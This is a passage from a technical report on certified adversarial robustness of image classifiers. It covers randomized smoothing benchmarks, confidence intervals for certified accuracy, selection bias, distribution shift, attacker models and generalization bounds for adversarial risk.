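| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 59.3% | smoothing, σ = 0.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 1.0 | 38.9% | smoothing, σ = 0.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | 66.04% | branch and bound |
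| ImageNet | ℓ2, 0.5 | 55.8% | smoothing, σ = 0.25 |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 1.0 | 44.0% | smoothing, σ = 0.5 |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 2.0 | 27.0% | smoothing, σ = 1 |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 3.0 | 20.4% | smoothing, σ = 1 |

The MNIST figure comes from *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, and the ℓ∞ figure comes from one of the networks that Konstantin Kaulen contributed to the 2026 verification competition. Kaulen ran the verifier on all 10,000 test images. The other six figures are the highest values at each radius in Sun and colleagues' tables. ImageNet figures for smoothing are usually computed on about 500 images, so a one-point difference between two methods may come from only five images.

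The six smoothing figures from Sun and colleagues understate what smoothing can do, because their comparison leaves out denoisers. In denoised smoothing, a diffusion model (a network trained to remove noise from images) cleans each noisy copy before an ordinary classifier labels it. The two networks together serve as the base classifier f, so the usual certificate applies. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* describes this as the state of the art and builds on it. At large radii, the diffusion model can misestimate the noise and produce images unlike those the classifier was trained on. Retraining the classifier to handle such images raised the MNIST figure from 89.8% to 92.0%.

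Certified accuracies for different norms can sometimes be compared. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so changing each by at most 2/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of at most about 0.43, which is inside the ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5. The 59.3% is therefore also a certified accuracy for ℓ∞ perturbations of 2/255 and can be compared with the 66.04%.

The table omits the much higher ℓ1 results that Lin and colleagues report on CIFAR-10. Their method reaches 86.1% at radius 0.5 and 81.0% at radius 3, while the best earlier method in their comparison reached 69.8% and 29.2%. They take the votes from a linear approximation of the network, so these percentages aren't certified accuracies of the smoothed network itself.

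## From certified test accuracy to the whole distribution

The 49% certified accuracy that Cohen and colleagues reported was measured on 500 ImageNet images. People who deploy the classifier care about the images it will receive later, so they need the population certified accuracy, the probability that the classifier classifies a new input from D correctly and the method certifies it. Certified test accuracy estimates that probability with a margin of error.

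Calculating the margin requires two conditions. The test inputs must be independent draws from D, and the developers must have fixed the classifier, the certification method and the radius before they saw the test set. Every test input then has the same probability π of receiving a mark of 1, and the number of marks Y among m inputs follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in m tosses of a biased coin. For a deterministic method, π is the population certified accuracy itself. (A classifier has already adapted to its training inputs, so bounds computed from those need different mathematics.)

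### The margin of error

The binomial interval contains every value of π compatible with the observed count. For 245 marks out of 500, the lower end is the π at which a count of 245 or more would have a probability of 2.5%, and the upper end is the π at which a count of 245 or fewer would have that probability. The resulting 95% interval runs from 44.5% to 53.5%. CERTIFY applies the same Clopper–Pearson method to the votes on one input, whereas here we apply it to the count of inputs. If researchers repeated the experiment with many new test sets, at least 95% of the intervals would contain π.

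Hoeffding's inequality gives a wider interval with a simpler formula. It limits the probability that the measured fraction is too high by t or more:

P( Y/m − π ≥ t ) ≤ exp(−2mt²)

The proof has three steps:

1. For any λ > 0, the event Y/m − π ≥ t is the same as exp(λ(Y/m − π)) ≥ exp(λt). By Markov's inequality, its probability is at most the mean of exp(λ(Y/m − π)) divided by exp(λt).
2. The marks are independent, so this mean is a product of m factors, one per input. Each factor is at most exp(λ²/(8m²)), because a mark is always between 0 and 1.
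3. The probability is therefore at most exp(λ²/(8m) − λt). The best choice is λ = 4mt, which gives exp(−2mt²).

The same limit holds for fractions that are too low. Setting the sum of the two limits equal to the failure probability β gives the half-width of the interval:

t = √( ln(2/β) / (2m) )

| Inputs marked 1 | Binomial 95% interval | Hoeffding 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 245 of 500 (49%) | 44.5% to 53.5% | 42.9% to 55.1% |
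| 60 of 500 (12%) | 9.3% to 15.2% | 5.9% to 18.1% |
| 4,900 of 10,000 (49%) | 48.0% to 50.0% | 47.6% to 50.4% |
| 1,200 of 10,000 (12%) | 11.4% to 12.7% | 10.6% to 13.4% |

The binomial half-width at 49% is about 1 point with 10,000 inputs, compared with 4.5 points with 500. But certifying 10,000 ImageNet images at 110 seconds each would take almost 13 days on one graphics card.

For a single radius, the binomial interval is better, especially at low accuracies, where Hoeffding's inequality does not account for the smaller variance. Hoeffding's width is useful for a whole curve of certified accuracy against radius. CERTIFY gives each input one radius, so the curve shows the fraction of inputs whose radius is at least r. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, a band of the same width, ±6.1 points for 500 inputs, contains the true curve at every radius simultaneously with 95% confidence.

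### Including the errors of smoothing

With randomized smoothing, some marks may come from false certificates. The correction in the previous section limits their number among the 500 test images but doesn't cover new images. A short argument covers both errors. Let a be the probability that the smoothed classifier g is correct and robust at radius r on an input drawn from D:

1. A share a of inputs are ones where g is correct and robust. Each of these receives a mark with probability at most 1.
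2. The remaining share, 1 − a, receive a mark with probability at most α each.
3. So π ≤ a + (1 − a)α, which rearranges to a ≥ (π − α)/(1 − α).

Any lower bound on π therefore gives a lower bound on a with the same confidence. For 245 marks out of 500, the one-sided 95% lower bound on π is 45.2%. With α = 0.001, the formula gives a lower bound on a that is 0.05 points smaller, so g is correct and robust at radius 0.5 on at least about 45% of the distribution.

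Correcting in two stages gives a weaker result. The previous section showed that g is correct and robust on at least 240 of the 500 images, and the binomial lower bound for 240 out of 500 is 44.2%. The failure probabilities of the two stages also add. The one-step bound doesn't need a union bound over the 500 certificates, because it limits the average rate of false marks, not the chance of having any. But like the correction for a fixed test set, it needs fresh noise for every image.

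### Which differences are too small to detect

If two classifiers have certified accuracies near 50%, measured on separate samples of 500 images, the accuracies must differ by about 6.2 points for the difference to be significant at the 95% level. With 10,000 images each, the threshold is about 1.4 points. The best ImageNet figure in the previous section at radius 0.5 is 55.8%, which is 6.8 points above the 2019 result. If those two figures came from separate samples of 500, the improvement, which took several years, would be only just significant.

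Testing both classifiers on the same images is more sensitive, and the result depends on how many images they disagree about. At radius 0.5, the σ = 0.25 classifier of Cohen and colleagues has a certified accuracy of 49% and the σ = 0.5 classifier has 46%, a difference of 15 images. If the first certified every image that the second did, plus 15 more, a split at least that uneven would arise by chance about once in 16,000 comparisons. If instead they disagreed on 75 images, with 45 certified only by the first and 30 only by the second, a split at least that uneven would arise by chance about one time in ten. The two percentages are the same in both cases, so papers should publish the results for each image.

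### From the population to an attacker

A lower bound on population certified accuracy also limits how far an attacker can reduce the classifier's accuracy. Mangal and colleagues model an attacker as any rule, possibly randomized, that takes an input x and returns a perturbation of length at most ε. Perturbing every input from D by this rule produces a new distribution D′. They prove (Theorem 5.3) that, under an assumption about the true labels, the classifier's accuracy on D′ is at least its population certified accuracy on D, whichever rule the attacker uses.

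The proof is a chain of comparisons:

1. Accuracy on D′ is the probability that the classifier's answer at x + δ equals the true label of x + δ.
2. By assumption, perturbations of length up to ε don't change the true label, so the answer can be compared with the label of x instead.
3. The attacker's rule can't do more damage than the worst perturbation in the ball, which leaves the robust accuracy.
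4. Robust accuracy is at least population certified accuracy, for the same reason as on a test set.

The assumption requires the distribution to be separable, so any two inputs that D can produce with different true labels are at least 2ε apart. It also requires the true label to be constant over the ball around every input that D can produce. If two photographs of different classes were only 1.5ε apart, the image halfway between them would lie in both balls, and no classifier could label it correctly for both photographs. In a space that contains all such midpoints, a constant true label over each ball implies separability.

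Without the assumption, the theorem can fail. In the one-dimensional example, suppose again that the true label is sign(x), and take a classifier that always answers +1. Its answer never changes, so every prediction has a certificate, and its certified accuracy is 50%. An attacker with ε = 0.5 can move any input between 0 and 0.5 to just below 0, where the true label is −1 but the classifier still answers +1. About 3% of inputs lie in that range, so accuracy under attack is 47%, below the certified accuracy.

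The assumption is needed only when the prediction is compared with the true label of the perturbed input. Adversarial risk uses the clean input's label, so it is at most one minus the population certified accuracy even when the classes overlap.

Mangal and colleagues consider the assumption mild, given the earlier evidence from standard datasets. That evidence covers only the images in those datasets, and a larger sample could contain a closer pair. Mangal and colleagues also note that researchers can measure accuracy only on a test set, and that Hoeffding's inequality links it to accuracy on the whole distribution. For the ImageNet classifier, the full argument implies, with 95% confidence over the draw of the images and the noise, that g keeps an accuracy of at least about 45% against any attacker who receives images from D and changes each by an ℓ2 length of less than 0.5.

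### Test sets that influenced the model

The intervals above assume that the test set didn't influence the choice of classifier. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) examines how researchers tune networks trained for certification with interval bound propagation. Some tune for certified accuracy alone and others for the sum of clean and certified accuracy, but most papers don't report the tuning objective or procedure. The grid search in CTBENCH needed up to 250 evaluations per benchmark.

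The bias from picking the best σ on the test set grows with the number of settings tried. If 250 settings gave equally good networks with independent results near 50%, the best measured accuracy would be too high by about 1.4 points on 10,000 images and 6.3 points on 500. Real settings are tested on the same images, so their results are correlated and the bias is smaller.

A wider interval can account for the selection if the list of settings was fixed in advance. Dividing β by 250 raises the Hoeffding half-width from 1.4 to 2.1 points on 10,000 images, and from 6.1 to 9.6 points on 500. This doesn't work for a search that chooses each new setting after seeing earlier test results, because the list then depends on the test set. Tuning on separate data avoids the problem. When Kaulen and colleagues repeated their own tuning on a held-out fifth of the training set, the results were always worse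 than with tuning on the test set. Some of the gap may come from training on fewer images, so it doesn't measure the selection bias exactly.

### The best σ at each radius

Published tables for randomized smoothing often report the best noise level for each radius. The ImageNet results of Cohen and colleagues look like this when separated by classifier:

| Classifier | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
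|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| σ = 0.5 | 46% | 37% | 0% | 0% |
| σ = 1 | 38% | 33% | 19% | 12% |
| Best σ at each radius | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |

As an earlier section explained, no single classifier achieves the last row, so it isn't an estimate of any population certified accuracy. (Cohen and colleagues' summary table lists σ = 0.5 for radius 2.0, but their detailed results show that this must be a misprint for σ = 1.)

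Dividing β by three corrects the margin of error. The band for 500 images widens from 6.1 to 6.9 points and then covers all three curves at every radius, so it is valid whichever σ the reader picks. The bigger decision is which single classifier to report. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) fixes one σ per method, the one with the largest area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius, so a single classifier achieves the whole reported curve. But that area is also the average certified radius, so the rule favours easy inputs in the way that Sun and colleagues criticize. If the developers measure the area on the test set, they also use the same images to choose σ and to report the results.

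### Ten networks and two halves of a test set

An interval computed from test inputs applies only to the network tested, not to others trained with the same recipe. Le and Cao (2026), in *Verifying Local Robustness of Pruned Safety-Critical Networks*, first studied pruning, which sets a network's smallest weights to zero. They used MNIST and a set of Mars images, which the network classifies as showing frost or not. For each pruning level, they verified ten networks on 100 test images, as in the seed experiment described earlier.

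They concluded that pruning 40% to 50% of the weights is best for MNIST and 70% to 80% for Mars frost, but the evidence is weak. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.007 on MNIST, the average number of certified images rose from 54.3 without pruning to 59.7 with 40% pruning. The standard deviations across networks were 28.9 and 27.1, so the increase of 5.4 has a standard error of about 12.5 if the two groups are treated as independent.

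The paper's revised version, whose new title is the one about model seeds cited earlier, drops the question of pruning and examines the ten unpruned networks on each dataset. Le and Cao divided the 100 images into two halves of 50 and asked whether the networks with the most certificates on one half also had the most on the other. The answer differed between the datasets:

| Dataset | ℓ∞ radius | Correlation between the halves |
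|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 98.9% |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 98.6% |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 96.6% |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 83.4% |
| Mars frost | 0.0005 | 41.6% |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 31.1% |
| Mars frost | 0.0007 | 45.5% |
| Mars frost | 0.0008 | 57.6% |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 73.3% |

Le and Cao conclude that a seed that does well on one test set may not do well on another, so picking the best seed after verification may not produce a better network. The advice is sound, but the Mars frost correlations could be low because the samples are small. At radius 0.0006, the networks' certified counts had a standard deviation of only 5.9 out of 100. A certified accuracy of 62% measured on 50 images has a sampling error of up to 6.9 points, which is enough to hide real differences that small. The MNIST networks differed by 20 points or more, so the same noise did not change their ranking.

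The correlations are also uncertain, because each one comes from only ten networks. Using a standard approximation, the 95% interval for the correlation of 31.1% runs from about −40% to 79%, and the interval for 83.4% runs from 43% to 96%. The experiment therefore can't show whether the ranking of Mars frost networks carries over to new images, but it does show that the differences between seeds on MNIST come from the networks rather than from the particular 50 images.

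Le and Cao also compiled the improvements in certified accuracy that 11 papers reported, which range from 2.04 to 9.85 points. None of the papers gives a confidence interval. A 2.04-point gain exceeds the sampling error on 10,000 images, but it could still come from a favorable random seed. The standard deviation between seeds on MNIST is far above the largest of these gains. On Mars frost it was 11.8 points at the largest radius, which is not much more than 9.85. Both figures come from tiny networks with ordinary training, and networks trained for certification may vary much less. A paper that claims a better method should still report results for several seeds.

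### Inputs from a different distribution

If the input distribution changes after testing, the interval applies only to the old population. In the one-dimensional example, the classifier has a population certified accuracy of 93.3% at radius 0.5. If the class means move from ±2 to ±1, that accuracy falls to 69.1%. No test set drawn before the move can reveal this, however large it is. The individual certificates stay valid because their proofs don't involve D.

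Experiments on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with blur, noise, weather effects and other corruptions at five levels of severity, show the same pattern. *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022) reports that, for a smoothed classifier trained with Gaussian noise, certified accuracy at radius 0 fell from 68.6% at the mildest level to 59.6% at the most severe, and the average certified radius fell from 0.392 to 0.298. Four other training methods lost between 7.5 and 12 points of accuracy. *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions* (2021) found that the certified robustness of smoothed models falls by up to 56% on corruptions that mostly affect the coarse structure of an image.

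Theorem 5.3 does cover shifts in which each input moves by at most ε, since an attacker's rule can represent them. For larger shifts, *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (2022) smooths the classifier over random changes, such as colour shifts, and bounds how far accuracy can fall as a function of the Wasserstein distance between the old and new distributions. This distance is the smallest average change that turns inputs from one distribution into inputs from the other. It is 1 in the example, because every input moves by 1. Using the bound requires a limit on this distance, which can't be found from the original test set.

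A drop in the share of inputs that receive certificates is a warning sign that needs no labels. When the means move from ±2 to ±1, that share falls from 93.9% to 75.8%. The warning isn't reliable, though, because if only the correct labels change, accuracy falls while the share stays the same.

### Attackers who choose the starting input

The theorem's attacker receives an input from D and may only perturb it. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, point out that many real attackers aren't restricted this way. Spammers design images from scratch to get past a filter, and malware authors can write any program that still does its job. An attacker trying to get objectionable pictures onto a social network can start from whichever picture works. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match must start from a given video, but can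 crop or re-film it, which changes it by far more than a small ε.

Gilmer and colleagues describe the standard measure of robustness as "an expectation over the data distribution, not a worst case guarantee". The 6.7% adversarial risk in the example doesn't apply to an attacker who can choose the starting input. It also gives little protection against an attacker who receives random inputs but needs only one success, because that attacker has an even chance of succeeding within ten inputs and a 97% chance within 50.

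Some attackers don't need to perturb inputs. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary inputs until the classifier gets one wrong. The example classifier gets 2.3% of clean inputs wrong, so the attacker has an even chance of finding an error within about 30 attempts. Robust training often lowers clean accuracy, which makes this attack easier.

The certificates remain true for inputs an attacker chooses, as long as smoothing uses fresh noise. But the attacker can choose an input whose certified label is wrong, so a true certificate may not help the defender.

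Ian Goodfellow, a coauthor, takes a different view in the same paper, arguing that developers should try to approximate the conditions the model will face, including how often attackers are present. He considers it too optimistic to assume that there are no attackers and too pessimistic to assume that every input is an attack. In one example from the paper, a model trained on adversarial examples is preferable to an undefended model only if attackers supply at least 7.1% of inputs.

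The same calculation applies to the smoothed ImageNet classifiers. The σ = 0.25 classifier gets 67% of clean images right but has no certificates at radius 1, while the σ = 0.5 classifier gets 57% right and has 37% certified accuracy at that radius. If only certified predictions count as successes under attack, the second is better when attackers supply more than 21% of the inputs (10/47). The calculation assumes attackers start from random images, and an attacker who chooses the starting image can push the accuracy on attacked inputs to 0%.

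## Bounding adversarial risk from training data

The intervals in the previous section need inputs that played no part in training. A generalization bound works from the training examples themselves. A network can memorize its training images, so its loss on them is usually too low, and the bound adds a term for how much too low it could be:

adversarial risk ≤ training adversarial loss + complexity term

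With probability at least 1 − β over the draw of N training examples, this inequality holds simultaneously for every classifier in a chosen class, such as all networks of one architecture whose weights stay within some limit. The bound therefore applies to whichever member training picks after seeing the data.

### Where the complexity term comes from

The simplest class is a list of K classifiers that somebody fixes before seeing the data. For any one of them, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the training loss is too low by t or more to exp(−2Nt²). By the union bound, the probability that this happens to at least one of the K classifiers is at most K times as large. Setting that equal to β gives the complexity term:

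t = √( ln(K/β) / (2N) )

The attacker doesn't change this argument, because the adversarial loss is a 0 or a 1 for each example, just like the ordinary loss.

Most classes are infinite, and then the usual tool is Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can fit random noise. Flip a fair coin for each training example to get a sign σᵢ of +1 or −1, find the classifier whose losses line up best with the signs, and average the result over all coin flips:

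Rad = average over σ of [ max over f of (1/N) Σ σᵢ · loss(f, xᵢ, yᵢ) ]

A class with only one classifier has a complexity of 0. If for any signs the class contains a classifier that has loss 1 exactly where the sign is +1, the complexity is 1/2. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, apply the standard theorem to the adversarial loss:

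adversarial risk ≤ training adversarial loss + 2·Rad + 3√( ln(2/β) / (2N) )

If the complexity is 1/2, the right-hand side is above 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. The last term is small, at 1.8 percentage points for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and β = 0.05.

### When a held-out test isn't enough

For a single trained network with plenty of spare data, a held-out test gives a much tighter bound on adversarial risk than the training data does. But it can't support a claim about a learning procedure. Suppose a hospital wants to know how many scans it must collect for adversarial training to reach an adversarial risk of 10%. It has no network to test yet, and once it does, the test's confidence interval will cover only that network. Testing also can't show that every algorithm needs at least that many scans.

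Data can also be too scarce to hold some out for testing. If the hospital has 200 scans and holds out 100, the network trains on half the data, and the Hoeffding interval is still 13.6 points wide on each side. With a generalization bound, the hospital can use all 200 scans both to train the network and to bound its adversarial risk.

### Computing the training loss

The training adversarial loss is hard to compute. Yin and colleagues point out that even for a network with one hidden layer, it requires maximizing a non-concave function over the perturbation ball, where a search can get stuck short of the maximum. As on a test set, attacks underestimate the loss and certificates overestimate it. A bound calculated from the attack's figure can therefore be false. Using the certified figure keeps the bound valid, but that figure may be far too high if the network wasn't trained for certification.

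Certifying the whole training set is also slow. At the speeds Cohen and colleagues reported for randomized smoothing, the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images would take almost nine days on one graphics card, and ImageNet's 1.28 million would take about four and a half years. A random sample is a reasonable shortcut, because the quantity is an average over a fixed list of images. Certifying 500 randomly chosen images estimates that average to within about 6 percentage points with 95% confidence, and the estimate's failure probability adds to β.

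### Linear classifiers

For a linear classifier, the training adversarial loss has an exact formula, and the effect of the attacker on the complexity term is easy to follow. Let the classifier predict the sign of w·x, where x has d values, and let the attacker change each value by up to ε. The margin y(w·x) is positive when the prediction is right. The weights satisfy ‖w‖ₚ ≤ W, where ‖w‖ₚ is the p-th root of the sum of |wⱼ|ᵖ. The derivation of Yin and colleagues, slightly simplified, goes like this:

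1. To lower the margin, the attacker moves every value by ε against the sign of its weight. The worst margin is therefore y(w·x) − ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. This is the dual norm of ℓ∞, meaning that it gives the largest change that an ℓ∞ perturbation of size 1 can cause.
2. The loss is a decreasing function of the worst margin. If it changes by at most L per unit of margin, the complexity of the losses is at most L times the complexity of the worst margins.
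3. Multiplying the worst margins by the coin signs and adding them up gives two parts. The part from y(w·x) produces the ordinary complexity, without an attacker. The other part is −ε‖w‖₁ · (σ₁ + … + σ_N).
4. A sum of N random signs has an average size of at most √N, and ‖w‖₁ is at most W·d^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1. Dividing by N shows that the attacker adds at most the following to the complexity:

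εW · d^(1/q) / √N

Yin and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, showing that the adversarial complexity is at least as large as both the ordinary complexity and a constant times the extra term. The dependence on dimension is therefore unavoidable unless p = 1, when d^(1/q) = 1. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, d^(1/q) is about 55 when the weights have a bounded ℓ2 norm and 3,072 when only the largest weight is bounded.

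Despite the factor of 55, the extra term is small compared with the ordinary complexity. With N = 50,000, ε = 8/255 and an ℓ2 limit on the weights, it is 0.0078W. If the pixel values are around 0.5, each image has an ℓ2 length of about 28, and the ordinary complexity is at most about 0.124W, so the attacker adds only about 6%. The ordinary complexity also grows with d, because images with more pixels are longer vectors.

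To isolate the effect of dimension, Yin and colleagues trained linear classifiers on 1,000 MNIST digits at 196, 784 and 3,136 pixels, rescaled so that each image kept about the same ℓ2 norm. The gap between training and test adversarial error grew with the number of pixels. A penalty on ‖w‖₁ shrank the gap, as the formula predicts.

Other measures of complexity can lead to a different conclusion. The VC dimension of a class is the largest number of inputs that its classifiers can label in every possible way. Yin and colleagues mention a proof by Daniel Cullina and coauthors that the VC dimension of linear classifiers doesn't increase when an attacker is present, so bounds based on VC dimension can't explain why robust training generalizes worse for these classifiers.

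### Neural networks

For neural networks, Yin and colleagues prove a lower bound on the adversarial complexity that grows with √d. The bound applies to the class of all ReLU networks whose layers have spectral norms with a product of at most r. A layer's spectral norm is the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector. The adversarial complexity of this class is at least a constant times rε√(d/N), plus a term that doesn't depend on the attacker. Known upper bounds on the ordinary complexity of similar classes grow only with the logarithm of d. The result concerns the worst network in the class, so a particular trained network may still generalize well.

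An upper bound is harder to derive, because no formula gives a network's worst margin. Khim and Loh (2019), in *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation*, replace the network f with another function whose ordinary loss is at least the adversarial loss of f. Standard bounds on the new function's ordinary risk then also bound the adversarial risk of f.

For linear classifiers, the supremum transform is exact because it uses the worst score in the ball, w·x − yε‖w‖*, where ‖w‖* is the dual norm of w. For neural networks, the tree transform follows every path from the first hidden layer to the output and lets the attacker choose a separate perturbation for each path. A real attacker must use one perturbation for all paths, so the transform overstates the damage.

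For the two-unit network from the section on deterministic proofs, the tree transform and interval bound propagation both give a worst score of 1 − 4ε at (1, 0). The true worst score is 1 − 2ε. The two methods also agree for deeper networks, because both allow a different worst-case perturbation for each path.

The complexity of the transformed networks is at most

(product of the row sums after layer 1) × (F·R + A·ε) × (√(2k ln 2) + 1) / √N

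The row sum of a layer is the largest sum of absolute weights going into one unit. F is the square root of the sum of the squared weights in the first layer, R is the largest ℓ2 length of an input, A is the largest dual norm of a first-layer unit's weights, and k is the number of hidden layers. For the network with two hidden units, with inputs of length up to 1 and ε = 0.3, this term is (2)(2 + 0.6)(2.18)/√N, or 11.3/√N. The bound includes twice this term, so bringing its contribution down to 5 percentage points takes about 205,000 examples.

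Khim and Loh conclude that perturbations have a somewhat limited effect on generalization, while Yin and colleagues stress that perturbations unavoidably worsen it in high dimensions. The two papers' results for linear classifiers agree mathematically. Khim and Loh directly limit the dual norm of the weights, so the dimension does not appear explicitly in their bound but affects how large that limit must be.

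This kind of bound covers a substitute loss that is never smaller than the adversarial loss, so it also limits the adversarial risk. However, it can't limit the gap between training and test accuracy under attack, as *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) points out. Yin and colleagues also bound a substitute loss, for networks with one hidden layer. Their substitute comes from a semidefinite relaxation, another way to bound the worst score, and their bound has no explicit √d factor if the first layer's absolute weights have a limited sum.

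Training also minimizes a smooth loss instead of the number of errors. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) shows that if the smooth adversarial loss is close to its minimum over the distribution, the adversarial risk is also close to its minimum. The risk's distance from its minimum is bounded by a function of the loss's distance from its own, which is linear under some conditions and concave in general. How many examples it takes to estimate the smooth loss well enough is still an open question.

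### How many examples robust learning takes

An upper bound can be loose, so it doesn't prove that robust learning needs more data. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) prove that robust learning does need more data for a specific distribution, which extends the one-dimensional example from the start of this report to d dimensions. An input of class y is yθ plus Gaussian noise, where θ is an unknown vector of length √d, so a typical entry is about 1 in size.

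A simple learner averages the examples, each multiplied by its label, and uses the average as the weight vector w. Suppose that d = 10,000, every entry of θ is +1 or −1, the noise has standard deviation 5, and the attacker may change each value by 0.5. The adversarial risk falls quickly as the learner gets more examples:

| Training examples | Error without an attack | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|
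| 1 | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |
| 5 | under 0.1% | about 43% |
| 10 | under 0.1% | about 0.4% |

After one example, each entry of w is the correct ±1 plus noise five times as large. The noise mostly cancels when the classifier adds up 10,000 entries, so the prediction on a clean input is nearly always right. But the attacker can subtract ε‖w‖₁ from the margin, and the noise makes ‖w‖₁ about four times larger than it would be without the noise. Averaging N examples shrinks the noise by a factor of √N, which also reduces the attacker's advantage.

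In general, Schmidt and colleagues let the noise grow with d^(1/4), which is about the most that a learner with one example can tolerate. The averaging method then needs on the order of ε²√d examples to be robust. Schmidt and colleagues also prove that every algorithm needs at least a constant times ε²√d/ln d examples. With fewer examples, the adversarial risk is almost 50% on average, about the same as ignoring the input.

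In the proof, θ is drawn at random. An algorithm can do no better than estimate θ from the training data, and with few examples every entry of the estimate is smaller than ε. The attacker can therefore subtract the estimate from every input of class +1 and add it to every input of class −1, without knowing the classifier. The two classes then look identical to anyone who has only the training data.

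Robust learning does not need extra examples for every data distribution. In a second model, every input value is +1 or −1 and agrees with the class pattern slightly more than half the time. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds each value to +1 or −1, whichever is nearer, undoes any change smaller than 1, so one example is enough. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and a fixed thresholding layer reduced the number of images needed for robust training. The layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

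Schmidt and colleagues also trained networks on subsets of three image collections. The networks needed significantly more training images to reach a given accuracy under attack than to reach the same accuracy on clean images. The difference was clearest on SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 house-number photographs, where clean accuracy levelled off well before accuracy under attack did. These experiments used one kind of network and training, so unlike the proof, they can't show that every method needs the extra data.

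### Robust overfitting

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training produced a far larger gap between training and test accuracy than ordinary training does. Schmidt and colleagues trained a network that could fit the whole training set under attack, but its test accuracy was only 47% under attack, compared with 87% on clean images. Yin and colleagues put the training accuracy of such a network under attack at about 96%, so the gap was roughly 49 points. On MNIST, accuracy under attack was about 90%, with a small gap.

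Longer adversarial training can raise the adversarial loss on new images even as the adversarial loss on the training images keeps falling. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026) describe this effect, known as robust overfitting, in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, and credit it to a 2020 paper by Leslie Rice and coauthors.

By 2022 better methods had reduced the gap, but *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* still put it at 20 points, with about 80% accuracy under attack on training images and 60% on test images. Since then, the best test accuracy on the RobustBench leaderboard has risen to 75.28% for ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255. That figure doesn't include training accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the gap has narrowed. In September 2026, Hanneke and Shaeiri still listed reducing robust overfitting as a question for future work.

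These gaps also limit how small a valid bound can be. If a network's training loss is 49 points below its true risk, any bound that covers the network must have a complexity term of at least 49 points. All of these accuracies come from attacks, so the true gaps may differ somewhat.

### Learning a vote instead of a single classifier

In ordinary learning theory, if some classifier in a class with VC dimension v makes no errors, a learner can pick any classifier in the class that fits the training data, and a number of examples roughly proportional to v is enough. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, found a class with VC dimension 1 for which this approach fails under attack, however many examples the learner gets.

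With 100 training examples, the construction works roughly as follows. There are 300 perturbation balls that don't overlap. Every classifier in the class answers +1 everywhere, except at one special point in each of 100 of the balls, where it answers −1. No two classifiers share a special point. The true label is always +1, and the inputs are the centres of the 200 balls in which one of the classifiers has no special points, so that classifier has an adversarial risk of 0.

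The learner sees at most 100 of the 200 balls that contain occurring inputs. It can choose a classifier with no special points in the balls it has seen, but the classifier's 100 special points then lie in the 200 balls the learner hasn't seen. Only half of these unseen balls contain occurring inputs, so on average about 50 of the 200 occurring inputs are vulnerable, an adversarial risk of 25%. With more training examples, a larger set of balls causes the same failure, and combining these constructions gives a single class for which the failure occurs at every sample size.

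A majority vote among any three of the classifiers solves the problem. No two classifiers share a special point, so at most one of the three is wrong at any given point, and the vote outputs +1 everywhere. The vote isn't in the original class, and learners that may return such a classifier are called improper. Montasser and colleagues proved that an improper learner can robustly learn every class with finite VC dimension, but the number of examples in their bound could grow exponentially with v.

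Two papers removed the exponential growth in 2026. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, trains many classifiers on random resamples of the data and takes a majority vote. Hanneke and Shaeiri train one classifier on every possible subset of the data, which is the same as keeping each example with probability 1/2, and let them all vote. When the class contains a perfectly robust classifier, their proof goes roughly like this:

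1. Remove one example from the training set and train the vote on the rest. Suppose that the vote then gets some perturbed version of this example wrong. At least half of the classifiers trained without the example are wrong there.
2. Every classifier whose subset includes the example is right there, because it is robust on its own training data. The mistakes of a classifier therefore reveal which examples its subset left out.
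3. Repeat this for each example, and let q be the number for which the vote fails. A classifier that is wrong on r of these must come from a subset that omits those r examples, and only one subset in 2ʳ does.
4. A class with VC dimension v can produce only a limited number of error patterns on q points. If q were larger than 60v, there would be too few patterns to account for all the subsets whose classifiers make many mistakes.

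At most 60v of the N removed examples can therefore fail, so a vote trained on N − 1 examples has an average adversarial risk of at most 60v/N. Hanneke and Shaeiri extend this to a bound that holds with high probability and to classes with no perfectly robust classifier. The number of examples needed is the same as for ordinary learning up to a constant factor, whatever perturbations the attacker uses.

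The VC result is consistent with Schmidt and colleagues' result because it covers the worst distribution, for which even ordinary learning of linear classifiers needs on the order of d examples. Their Gaussian distribution is easier, needing one example without an attacker and about √d examples with an attacker.

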